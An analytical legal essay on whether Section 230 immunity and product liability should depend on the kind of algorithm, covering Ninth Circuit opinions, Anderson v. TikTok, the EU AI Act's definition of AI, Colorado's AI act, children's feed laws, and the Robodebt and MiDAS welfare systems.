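Nelson argues from the word "publisher" that Section 230 protects only the traditional activities of publishing and distribution, as people understood them in 1996. He thinks much of what modern recommendation algorithms do falls outside those activities, and he calls the algorithms opaque and "incomprehensible, sometimes even to their own designers". He is mainly concerned with systems that tailor each feed to one user's habits and preferences. He thinks Facebook's 2009 ranking was different because it did not personalise the feed, learn from individual habits, or promote or hide posts for what they said. He therefore wanted the full court to wait for a case about a modern, personalised feed.

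Berzon would limit the role of "publisher" to deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. She thinks a platform that recommends posts or introduces users to each other is more like "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". In her view, every recommendation conveys the platform's own message, whether the platform produced it with a personalised algorithm, an engagement ranking or "by hand". If precedent had allowed it, she would have held that Section 230 did not bar the Rohingya claims.

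The two judges also disagreed about which kind of algorithm Facebook had used, although they had read the same complaint. Berzon pointed out in a footnote that, according to the complaint, Facebook recommended content based on users' "previously expressed interests" and connected people who had similar ones, which sounds personalised. Under Nelson's approach, the kind of algorithm could have decided the case.

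The majority opinion, which Nelson also wrote, reasoned in the opposite direction from both concurrences. It inferred that because *Dyroff* protected a learned, personalised system, a cruder one must be protected too. This assumes that sophistication can only count against a platform. In his concurrence, Nelson makes the same assumption but would remove protection from advanced systems, while Berzon rejects the assumption.

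### The acquaintance on the phone

Both concurrences draw on Judge Robert Katzmann's partial dissent in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case in the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives alleged that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's material to people likely to sympathise with it. The majority held that Section 230 barred the claims because publishers arrange and distribute other people's material, whether or not they automate it.

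Katzmann agreed that Facebook was immune for failing to remove Hamas's posts, but disagreed that it was immune for suggesting friends, groups and events. He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything two authors have written, phones one to say they would get on, and keeps calling back with more names. He argued that nobody would call this person the publisher of the other authors' books. He thought Facebook was likewise sending its own message when it told each user that he or she in particular would like something.

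The acquaintance makes a recommendation and has also studied the person he is making it to. Berzon treats the recommendation as enough to take a platform outside immunity, while Nelson gives more weight to the study of the individual. A newspaper's list of summer books favours Berzon's view, because the list is plainly the newspaper's own message even though the newspaper knows nothing about any particular reader. But the newspaper has chosen the books and praised them in words. A feed that puts a stranger's post at the top conveys at most that the user might want to read it, and a legal claim about a dangerous post usually depends on what the stranger wrote.

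### Whose speech is a feed?

The judges who would narrow immunity draw a second argument from a free-speech case. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, but it explained that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide what a feed shows and in what order. The First Amendment protects those choices, much as it protects an editor who compiles an anthology.

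The Court did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurrence that if people at a company decide which views to promote and write an algorithm to promote them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She found it much less clear what the company is expressing if the algorithm just shows each user whatever that user seems to like.

Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit used *Moody* to deny immunity in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's "For You" page, a feed tailored to each user, had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson videos of a "Blackout Challenge" in which people choked themselves. She died attempting it, and her mother sued. The judges reasoned that Section 230 did not cover the feed, because the law covers only information "provided by another" and the feed was TikTok's own speech under *Moody*. They emphasised that TikTok had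 shown her the videos without her asking, and suggested that the answer might differ for videos she had found by searching.

EFF and several other groups told the full Third Circuit that the panel had misread the law, but the court declined to rehear the case in October 2024. TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank, called *Anderson* the first appellate decision to deny Section 230 protection to algorithmic recommendations.

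A few months later, the Fourth Circuit upheld Facebook's immunity in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a suit brought by the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of the nine people murdered in the Charleston church. The judges compared Facebook with a newspaper editor, who also arranges other people's writing to attract readers, and held that a publisher is still a publisher when it uses a different method. One judge partly disagreed because she regarded Facebook's suggestions that users join particular groups as its own speech. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in October 2025 (ABA Journal), which left the conflict between the appeals courts in place.

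*Anderson* is too quick to draw conclusions about Section 230 from free speech law. *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that the *Moody* majority never addressed the statute. An anthology can be the editor's expression while the poems in it remain other people's work. Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a court's ruling against Prodigy, which had made its own choices about what to leave on its message boards. If such choices forfeited immunity, the statute would not cover the situation that prompted it.

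The best reply is that Nylah Anderson's mother was complaining about what TikTok did with the videos. TikTok could have kept them available to adults who looked for them without showing them to a ten-year-old. This is a strong argument about cause, because the feed was probably a but-for cause of Nylah's death. But the videos probably were too, and the statute has no rule for cases where the harm required both.

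Barrett's doubt also complicates the line Nelson draws. A feed that follows each user's behaviour very closely is the clearest example of the personalised systems Nelson would leave unprotected, but it is also the kind Barrett found hardest to describe as the company's own speech. So if immunity ends where the platform's own speech begins, this feed may keep its immunity while a cruder one loses it. For instance, a single hand-written rule that moved one party's posts down the page would be obviously expressive. Nelson noticed the problem and said the court might also wait for a case in which a platform had promoted or demoted posts because of its own values.

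### The same post in three feeds

Suppose a woman takes a drug because a stranger's post recommended it, and her kidneys fail. She could have seen the post in any of three feeds. The first lists the newest posts first, and she opened the app two minutes after the stranger wrote it. The second shows everyone the posts with the most reactions first, and this one had 9,000, many from pharmacists who objected to it. The third uses a learned system to predict what each person will read, and she had been reading about back pain.

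| Approach | Newest first | Most reactions first | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit precedent | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Goldman | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Knight Institute | Immune | Immune | Immune |
| Cernavskis | Probably immune | Depends on the feed | Depends on the feed |
| Nelson | Probably immune | Left open | Not immune |
| *Anderson* | Probably immune | Unclear | Not immune |
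| Berzon | Probably immune | Not immune | Not immune |

The case for protecting all three feeds is that publishers have always decided what deserves attention. Goldman, a law professor, argues that every decision to publish something promotes it over whatever the publisher rejected, and that book publishers don't leave their books in a warehouse. If courts stopped protecting promotion, he thinks, Section 230 would cover little beyond file-storage services like Dropbox. He also says that printers in colonial America would have happily used automation if they had had it.

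The Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a narrower rule in a brief for *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. The Supreme Court resolved the case in 2023 without deciding what Section 230 covers. The Institute would protect recommendations unless the platform contributed to the unlawfulness by doing more than amplifying the content. All three feeds would be protected for recommending the dosing post, because the stranger supplied the wrong number and the feeds only amplified it. A platform that hid housing advertisements from women could still lose protection. This rule is close to the Ninth Circuit's existing test of material contribution to illegality.

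Cernavskis proposes that courts examine each algorithm separately. That is sensible advice about how much of a platform to consider at once, but it doesn't tell a judge what to look for in the algorithm. Cernavskis would keep the *Barnes* test, and the Ninth Circuit already decided in *Dyroff* that a recommendation tool passes it. Examining each feed separately will change results there only if the court also adopts a narrower meaning of "publisher".

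Newest-first feeds would probably keep their immunity under every approach, even though in all three versions the woman takes the drug and would not have done so without seeing the post. Berzon's approach may protect simple services less than it seems to. If a suggestion made by hand counts as the platform's own message, then so does a volunteer's decision to pin a member's post to the top of a small forum.

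### Does "advanced" mean anything precise?

Nelson's line combines several properties that can occur separately. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), one of Berzon's own examples, a boy sued the dating app because it had matched him with adult men who abused him, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim. Berzon says the app matched users by how close they were to each other. Calculating distances takes only a few lines of code, but every user gets a different list. The matching was therefore personalised without being advanced, and neither half of Nelson's description determines whether it should have been immune. An algorithm could also be advanced without being personalised, such as an elaborate neural network trained to pick one front page for the whole country.

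Opacity, a third property, has little to do with publishing. A newspaper editor who can't explain why a story felt right for the front page is still an editor. An algorithm's opacity can make it harder for a claimant to prove what the algorithm did, but withdrawing immunity would not solve that problem of evidence.

The sophistication of a feed's algorithm also doesn't show how much harm the feed does. Suppose the most-reactions feed causes 10 overdoses by showing the dosing post to 100,000 people, like the ranking algorithm in the previous section. The personalised feed shows it to only 2,000 people, all of whom have been reading about pain. If 1 in 100 of them follows its advice, the personalised feed causes 20 overdoses, but if 1 in 1,000 does, it causes 2. The harm depends on whom the algorithm selects and how they react, and a court can't determine either from the type of algorithm.

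Nelson's instinct is still partly right. A company whose system has inferred that a user is ten years old and likes dangerous stunts can foresee what will happen if it shows her a choking video. An editor who picks one front page for everyone doesn't have that information. But the company's knowledge bears on whether it was careless, and the company would have the same warning if it used a hand-written rule based on the age in the child's profile.

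### Does every line burden speech?

People who want the widest immunity object that anything narrower will suppress lawful speech. They argue that a service that might have to pay for what it recommends can't check millions of posts, so it will stop recommending whole subjects, including useful discussions of drugs or suicide. In its brief in the Buffalo supermarket case, TechFreedom (2026) asked whether a service should lose its protection merely because it uses software, increasingly machine learning, to carry out its editorial judgments. New York's highest court didn't need to answer that question because it resolved the claims against the main defendants on causation.

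The expense of a lawsuit can also discourage a service that would win in the end. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, raises this worry about the August ruling on appeals. Tests that depend on how a particular algorithm works add to this expense, because a judge often can't apply them from the complaint alone, and the parties need engineers and internal documents. Cernavskis discusses this difficulty with her own proposal, along with the problem that learned systems can be black boxes.

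The usual reply is that a platform without immunity can still win. The claimant must prove carelessness or a defect, and must also prove that it was a close enough cause of the harm, which the Buffalo families could not do. The platform also keeps its First Amendment defence, which can be powerful. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old had died copying a dangerous practice described in a magazine, and a federal appeals court overturned the verdict for his family because the article did not amount to incitement. The magazine had no immunity and had published the article itself. If *Anderson* is right that a feed is the platform's own speech, TikTok can invoke the same protection for its feed.

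That reply addresses the fear of large judgments better than the fear of legal bills. A defence that would succeed in the third year of litigation does little to help a small forum that can't afford two. The Knight Institute's rule handles this problem well, since a judge can usually tell from the complaint whether the platform did anything beyond amplifying a post. Its weakness is that a company keeps its immunity even if it knows exactly what its feed is showing children.

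Nelson's concurrence also contains a way to deal with that company without classifying its algorithm. Before the internet, a newspaper was liable for a libel it printed even if nobody there knew the story was false, while a bookshop was generally liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. Nelson thinks, as Justice Clarence Thomas does, that courts should read "publisher" in light of this distinction. On that reading, Section 230 would remove the newspaper's kind of liability and leave the bookshop's. A similar rule could allow a suit over the dosing post if the platform kept showing it after three pharmacists had reported it, whichever of the three feeds the platform used.

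The Ninth Circuit has already rejected the distinction, and the majority in *Doe 1* dismissed it as making no difference. There is also a good practical objection to it, which is that a platform that becomes liable once somebody complains has a reason to delete whatever anyone complains about, including many lawful posts. Still, the worst allegations against platforms are that they knew what their feeds were doing and carried on, and the distinction fits those allegations better than a test of how advanced the feed is.

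### The request for a full-court rehearing

Only the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel sitting *en banc* (usually 11 judges) can overturn precedents like *Dyroff*. In May 2026, the Rohingya plaintiffs asked for an en banc rehearing. MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations* reports their argument that Section 230 should not protect platforms that recommend "dangerous third-party content to susceptible users". The panel told Meta to respond, and Meta opposed the request in June.

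Their case is an awkward one for changing the law. The trial judge dismissed it as filed too late, and the panel never said whether that was right, so, as Goldman notes, the case would stay dismissed even if the larger panel abolished the immunity. Nelson had a separate reason to wait, since he thought the 2009 algorithm was too old to be a useful test. Berzon wanted the court to act anyway.

The Ninth Circuit has refused a rehearing by a larger panel before. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2022), the request did not win a majority of the judges who could vote, although Berzon and Judge Ronald Gould supported it. A larger panel might be more receptive now, but many of the judges' views are unknown. partoftheappeal's blog post *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?* could not classify 15 of the 31 eligible judges.

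The court does not appear to have granted the new request. On 3 November 2026, another Ninth Circuit panel still cited *Doe 1* as authority in the Instagram trafficking case. The panel rejected the plaintiff's argument that *Moody* overruled *Dyroff*, citing a passage from Berzon's concurrence in which she criticizes the court's decisions for continuing to read "publisher" far too broadly.

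## What are the arguments for and against rules tied to technique?

Under Judge Nelson's proposal, the kind of algorithm a platform uses would determine whether it keeps an immunity. Other people would make liability depend on the kind of algorithm, usually with a stricter rule for systems that learn or act autonomously than for ordinary software. The basic reason, which the European Parliament gave in its 2017 resolution on robotics, is that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in somebody's hands. Chagal-Feferkorn (2019), in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, describes how the Parliament's transport committee applied this to cars. The committee would have kept the existing rules for cars that automate some driving tasks and written new ones for cars that automate all of them.

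### Faults that careful developers miss

Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen and prevented, which may not be much if the software is learned. Suppose the developer in version B cleans its records properly, but the model still recommends ten times the right dose for 1 patient in 10,000, each with some unusual combination of age, weight and kidney function. If the developer tests the model on n patients chosen at random:

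chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The chance that testing reveals the fault is about 10% with 1,000 patients, 63% with 10,000 and 95% with 30,000. If a reasonable developer would test 1,000, most developers who take reasonable care will release the faulty model, and the injured patient can't show that anyone was careless. In version A, a careful programmer can read every cell, so a mistyped 50 is good evidence of carelessness. The same negligence rule therefore tends to compensate A's patient and not B's, and a stricter rule for learned systems would remove this difference.

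This is the best argument for the technique approach, but existing law already solves part of the problem. Where software counts as a product, a tenfold overdose probably makes it defective, however careful the developer was. The argument is stronger in England, where a patient harmed by stand-alone software probably has to prove fault, but England could fix that by treating all software as a product. A special rule for learned systems would also leave out rule-based programs that are just as hard to test. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion combinations, too many for anyone to check.

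Supporters also point to opacity. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that people injured by AI have few remedies, partly because even its designers often can't explain its decisions. Developers also use contracts to limit their liability, and blame users for failing to supervise systems the users couldn't understand. Opacity depends partly on technique, but a company can use the same contract terms to limit its liability for a spreadsheet.

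Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, go further and would replace the inquiry into causation with strict or no-fault schemes for agents that choose their own steps, respond to the user and change strategy as they go, because nobody can separate the user's contribution from the system's. ARI, an American policy group, likewise says in its *AI Liability Report* (2025) that agents pose distinct risks, because they make decisions in settings nobody can fully predict. Mukherjee and Chang don't extend their argument to image generators, which they regard as tools because they always do the same kind of thing, even though the picture is unpredictable. They would probably treat the chatbot in version C as a tool too, like the table in version A, since it answers a question and the nurse decides what to do. Their argument would cover an agent that read the patient's file, chose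 a dose and ordered it from the pharmacy.

Their argument works better for copyright, which they also discuss, than for injuries. Copyright law requires identifying an author, but under joint and several liability a patient can recover the whole loss from either contributor, even if nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### A list that companies and insurers can read

A rule tied to a listed category also gives people notice. A company can check whether a system is on the list before buying or selling it, but may learn what "reasonable care" required only when a jury decides. In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a regulation along these lines. An annex would have listed high-risk AI systems, whose operators would have been strictly liable, for up to €2 million if somebody died or was injured, and would have had to carry insurance. Operators of other AI systems would have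 been liable only for fault. The European Commission instead proposed its easier rules of proof for AI cases.

The cap and the list would have helped insurers set premiums. But insurers also need to know how often a system causes harm, which is hard to estimate for a category as broad as "autonomous" or "learned" because it covers both spam filters and surgical robots. Chagal-Feferkorn adds that unpredictability is mainly a problem for insurers while a product is new. Once they have a few years of claims, they can price the overall rate of harm without predicting any single error. American insurers have already used a technique category, generative AI, but they used it to exclude harm from policies.

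Parliament's plan also combined a test of technology with a test that was largely about use. A system had to be AI, and it had to be on the high-risk list. A hand-written dosing table would have failed the first test even if dosing had been on the list.

### Chagal-Feferkorn's test

Herbosch thinks that lawyers should define AI by its autonomy, because definitions that name particular techniques need constant updating. Chagal-Feferkorn explains that autonomy is a bad basis for liability because it comes in degrees, with ten levels on one well-known scale. It also depends on the user, since drivers may ignore a GPS device near home and obey it without question in an unfamiliar city. Proposals to treat machines differently if they can replace a person would cover the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that does a cleaner's job and chooses its own route but hardly seems to need a special law.

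She starts instead from the main purposes of product liability, which are to make products safer, compensate victims and avoid discouraging useful inventions, and looks for features that make these harder to achieve. Her main tool is the "OODA loop", a model of decision-making with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. She compares the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine that used only the settings its operator typed in, with an imagined successor that would choose which medical journals to read, decide how much weight to give each finding, and pick a treatment. The successor's manufacturer could foresee and control less, so the threat of liability would do less to make the machine safer.

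Her final checklist has eight features. The more of them a system has, the weaker the case for ordinary product liability. A Roomba has none. An aircraft autopilot has two and perhaps a third, a driverless car three and perhaps two more, and a future "robo-doctor" six and perhaps a seventh. Applied to the dosing tool, with an extra version of C that can search the web, the checklist gives these results:

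| Feature | A (table) | B (trained model) | C (chatbot) | C with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate can't be measured | No | No | No | No |
| System controls more than two of the four stages | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chooses what kind of information to collect | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chooses its own sources | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sources change constantly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Replaces professionals in a complex field | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
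| Life-and-death decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must decide in real time | No | No | No | No |

The plain chatbot scores the same as the mistyped table because in both cases the nurse supplies the facts and gives the injection. Adding web search raises the score sharply, but it doesn't require a different kind of model. So although Chagal-Feferkorn wants separate treatment for some algorithms, her test is more sensible than a rule about neural networks, because it mostly measures how many decisions the developer has left to the system.

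The checklist sets no threshold for how many features are too many, as she acknowledges, so it gives companies less notice than a list would. It also leaves open what should replace product liability. In an earlier article, she argued that algorithms that replace professional judgment should face a reasonableness standard, like the people they replace. Under that standard, the robo-doctor's patient could have a harder case than the Roomba's owner, which is the opposite of what the European Parliament wanted for high-risk systems.

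Her findings on compensation also support both sides. Unpredictable systems may be hard to insure at first, so victims need the law more. But a case about a robo-doctor requires medical experts as well as programmers, so fewer lawyers will take it. Even in ordinary product cases, according to studies she cites, claimants receive only 37% to 57% of what defendants pay.

### The same loss, whatever the method

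One argument for the contribution approach is that the patient suffers the same injury in versions A, B and C. If the law compensates one of these patients and not another, it needs a reason that would make sense to the one who gets nothing. The fact that the developer was careful might be such a reason, but the fact that the software was a table doesn't seem to be.

A rule tied to technique also affects what developers build. Suppose a careful developer can offer the clinic a trained model that causes 2 unavoidable overdoses per 1,000 patients or a cruder table that causes 4, and each overdose costs $5,000. The average harm per patient is then $10 with the trained model and $20 with the table.

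| | Harm per patient | Developer pays if only learned systems face strict liability | Developer pays if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Table | $20 | $0 | $20 |

If only learned systems face strict liability, the developer saves $10 per patient by selling the more dangerous table. Twice as many patients get an overdose, and none of them can recover damages. A rule that excused learned systems would push developers toward them, even where a table was safer. Applying either negligence or strict liability to all systems avoids this particular distortion.

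A developer could also keep its trained model's answers but present them as a table. It could divide patients into 10 age bands, 10 weight bands and 5 levels of kidney function, run the model once for each of the 500 combinations, and record the answers. The clinic would then be running a table, and version B would look just like version A. A court could see through an obvious trick, but it would need to know how the developer had made the table, and a developer can have good reasons for doing the same thing, such as making the doses easy to check. Seeing through tricks also would not help with the developer that honestly chose the worse table because it was cheaper to defend.

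### Lines that age

Legislatures struggle to define AI. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, collected 100 official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a sundial or a cheap calculator, and another third had no definition. Only 17% of the policies named particular methods, such as neural networks or statistical modelling. Weitzel finds these definitions clearer than the rest and less likely to cover a sundial. But drafters who name methods have to guess which ones will turn out to be powerful, and a model's power also depends on its data and computing.

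Rules based on other technical criteria have similar problems. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Weitzel points out that less than four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that outperformed several leading ones and reportedly cost about $5.5 million to train.

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, conclude that there may be no right definition of robots or AI. They think California's law on social media bots was broad enough that a smartphone might make its owner a bot. They advise regulating "verbs, not nouns", which means writing rules about behaviour, whatever carries it out. For the clinic, such a rule might cover anyone who supplies software that recommends a drug dose, so it would apply to all three versions and to methods not yet invented. Where the law has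 to tell robots from people, they would have courts decide case by case using six functional criteria. If a written definition is unavoidable, they would have regulators write it and expect to replace it soon.

Flexible definitions of a technique give developers and insurers less notice of which rules apply. A court that classifies systems case by case can adapt to new technology, but a developer can't know in advance how its system will be classified. A definition that regulators replace every few years isn't much better for an insurer writing long-term policies. Rules based on what a system does avoid most of this problem, because a developer knows whether its software recommends doses.

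Neutral wording can also become outdated. Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that even laws that name no technology assume one, and that the assumption only becomes visible when something new arrives. American car safety standards, which Casey and Lemley use to make a different point, assume that drivers are human and may therefore exclude automated drivers that are better than human ones. Congress wrote Section 230 with message boards in mind, and courts now apply it to personalised feeds. The definition of a product as tangible property also seemed neutral until clinics began to buy software.

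So a supporter of the contribution approach can't write a general rule and then ignore technology. Courts still have to notice, for example, that a dose limit costs more to add to a chatbot than to a table. That is a reason to examine the facts of each system and to revise a general rule when its hidden assumptions turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't show that a rule naming neural networks would work better as technology changes.

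### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), reject both a uniform rule and a rule based on how the system works. They think conventional tort law can handle much of the opacity problem, because courts can often judge a defendant's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the model reached its answer. They see the choice between uniform and diverse rules as a harder problem, but think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, as a service, or as immune by analogy with Section 230. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the application and the type of harm. This gives product liability a more limited role than Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which described it as one of the most promising approaches to AI.

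On this view, versions A and B should have the same rule, because both are dosing software and both cause physical injury. The rule for version C depends on what the company sold. A chatbot built for dosing would fall under the same rule as A and B, while a general assistant that a nurse consulted might face a different one. The same language model could also fall under defamation law when it invents a criminal record and privacy law when it discloses somebody's address. Similarly, a hospital already faces different rules for a botched operation, a slippery floor and a leaked medical file.

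Rules based on use have a clear advantage over rules based on technique because uses change more slowly. Doctors used paper dosing tables long before they had computers, so a 1950 rule about dosing tools could still make sense today, while a rule about punched cards would not.

But uses can also be hard to classify. A health chatbot for the public could be a product like a thermometer or a service like a doctor's advice. Chagal-Feferkorn reports a distinction suggested by the law professor Jane Bambauer, in which apps that measure something resemble instruments and apps that supply knowledge resemble doctors. All three dosing tools would resemble doctors. Abraham and Sharkey also accept that they are going against a trend, since tort law has moved over the centuries from many separate rules towards one general standard of care. One reason to favour that trend is that, under separate rules,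 an injured person with a good case can lose it in an argument over categories. A different rule for each use is worth having only where the uses really differ, for instance because one carries severe risks that care can't remove.

### How the AI Act's definition changed

The European Union first proposed defining AI by a list of techniques, then dropped the list. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software developed with at least one technique in an annex, which the Commission could update. The annex had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, along with search and optimisation methods. The third group was so broad that it could have covered a spreadsheet that fits a trend line.

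The final Act has no such annex. It defines AI as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system doesn't have to adapt after release, so a model that never changes once the clinic installs it still counts.

The Act's explanatory text still refers to techniques, however. Recital 12 names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the ones that allow inference, which are two of the three groups in the old annex. The Commission's 2025 guidelines call them "AI techniques" and describe inference as involving how people build a system as well as how it runs. The Act might therefore still cover the developer who pastes a trained model's 500 answers into a table, although no inference takes place at the clinic.

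In other cases, the guidelines would produce odd results if compensation depended on them. They exclude systems that use established methods "such as linear or logistic regression" to speed up or approximate traditional optimisation. Suppose two developers use the same hospital records, in which every dose is ten times too high. One uses linear regression and the other trains a neural network. The correct dose of the drug is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but both systems learn 1 milligram per kilogram and recommend 50 milligrams for a 50-kilogram patient. The neural network is AI under the Act. The developer who used linear regression could argue that its system is not, although a court might answer that the exclusion covers only tools for optimisation. Version A could also be AI if its programmer had written it as an expert system.

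Days after the Commission first published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained that they were unclear (*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, 2025). The lack of clarity does limited damage in the AI Act, since many of the Act's strictest duties also depend on what a system is for. But if a patient's compensation depended on the definition, every developer of a borderline system would have a reason to dispute whether the definition covered it.

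### Feeds built from a child's data

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, generally bar platforms from showing a child an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed by how the platform selects posts. A feed counts if it uses information about the child or the child's device to choose or order other users' posts. There are exceptions, including for searches and for posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow.

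Of the three feeds in the previous section, the newest-first and most-reactions feeds would remain lawful for children, because neither uses the individual child's data. The personalised feed would need consent. This line resembles Nelson's but is more precise, because it depends on that single property. The two laws cover a one-line rule that shows more football to anyone who has liked two football videos, but they don't cover even the most advanced feed if it shows everyone the same posts. Because they regulate the data that goes into a feed, a platform can't avoid them by replacing a learned system with a hand-written one.

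The same line would be useless for the clinic, because all three versions use the patient's weight, as good dosing software must. Personal data makes a feed better at holding a child's attention, which is the danger the laws address, but it generally makes a dose safer. A line that suits one use can therefore be wrong for another, which supports Abraham and Sharkey.

In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit largely refused to block SB 976, though it blocked a provision about hiding like counts. The court held that whether a feed is the platform's own expression depends on facts about the particular algorithm, so a trade association couldn't settle the question for all its members at once. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges. SB 976's requirement that platforms work out which users are children is due to begin in January 2027. New York's attorney general proposed rules in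 September 2025, and the state's restrictions take effect 180 days after the final rules are issued.

### Colorado's "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 AI act came closest to making causal contribution part of an AI law. It imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, which it defined as AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome.

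This test is weaker than causation in tort. A recommendation that the nurse ignored would still meet it, because the recommendation was capable of changing the dose. That makes sense for duties that apply before anyone is hurt, since nobody yet knows which recommendations a nurse will follow. The test would be too loose for deciding compensation.

The contribution test also depended on a technique test, because it applied only to output from an AI system, which the act defined by inference, much as the European Union does. If choosing a dose counted as a health care decision, the act would have covered the trained model and the chatbot but probably not the mistyped table, although the nurse relied on all three in the same way. Because the act mainly concerned discrimination, the overdose would have mattered only if the errors fell disproportionately on a protected group, such as older patients.

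| Line | A (table) | B (trained model) | C (chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act proposal, 2021 (list of techniques) | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
| AI Act, final version (inference) | Probably not covered | Covered, with doubt about simple regression | Covered |
| Children's-feed test, if a law applied it to doses (personal data) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's original act (AI output that could alter a decision) | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
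| Casey and Lemley's approach (software that recommends doses) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The Colorado act never took effect in its original form. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge froze its enforcement. In May, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that still depends on how far software influences a decision and is due to take effect in January 2027.

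State attorneys general enforce these laws, so an injured person can't sue under them directly. But many American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness, unless the legislature has ruled that out. Where a legislature draws the line can therefore affect tort cases indirectly. Suppose a child takes 50 milligrams of a drug after seeing the stranger's post in a personalised feed that the platform showed without a parent's consent. The family could cite the breach as evidence of carelessness. If the child had seen the same post in the most-reactions feed, there would be no breach, and the family would need other evidence that the platform was careless.

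## Does the kind of algorithm predict how much harm is done?

A stricter rule for learned systems makes most sense if they usually do more harm than simple programs doing the same job, because the kind of algorithm would then be an easy way to identify dangerous software. Otherwise, the rule would burden safe products and miss harmful ones.

The evidence is hard to interpret because the software's method, goal and deployment tend to change together. The method is how the software computes its answer, such as from a table or with a neural network. The goal is what its makers built it to achieve, such as a correct dose or more time spent on an app. Deployment is how an organisation uses the output, including who checks it and what happens if nobody does. For example, a mistyped dosing table does much less harm in a clinic where a pharmacist reviews every prescription.

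### Division by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm with very little mathematics. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to identify people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office held only annual figures. The scheme therefore used "income averaging", which spread a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$300.

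averaged income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

supposed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$300) = A$4,550

The student owes nothing. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that this mistake is especially likely to affect people without regular full-time hours, and students, because their academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. Those affected then had to disprove debts that could date back to 2010–11.

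Estimates of Robodebt's scale differ because they count different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government's statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. No single error rate describes the scheme, because the legal defect affected every debt based on averaging alone, even when the person owed something.

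The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then it had faced heavy public criticism for about three years, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The royal commission, a public inquiry, heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that it referred several of them for civil and criminal prosecution. The government paid the compensation, and a court approved a further settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

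### Fraud by default

Michigan's MiDAS, a US$52 million system for unemployment benefits, made a similar mistake. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records, and it could spread a worker's pay evenly across a three-month period. If the figures did not match and the claimant did not answer a questionnaire in time, the system could also issue a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with large penalties, and seized some people's wages and tax refunds.

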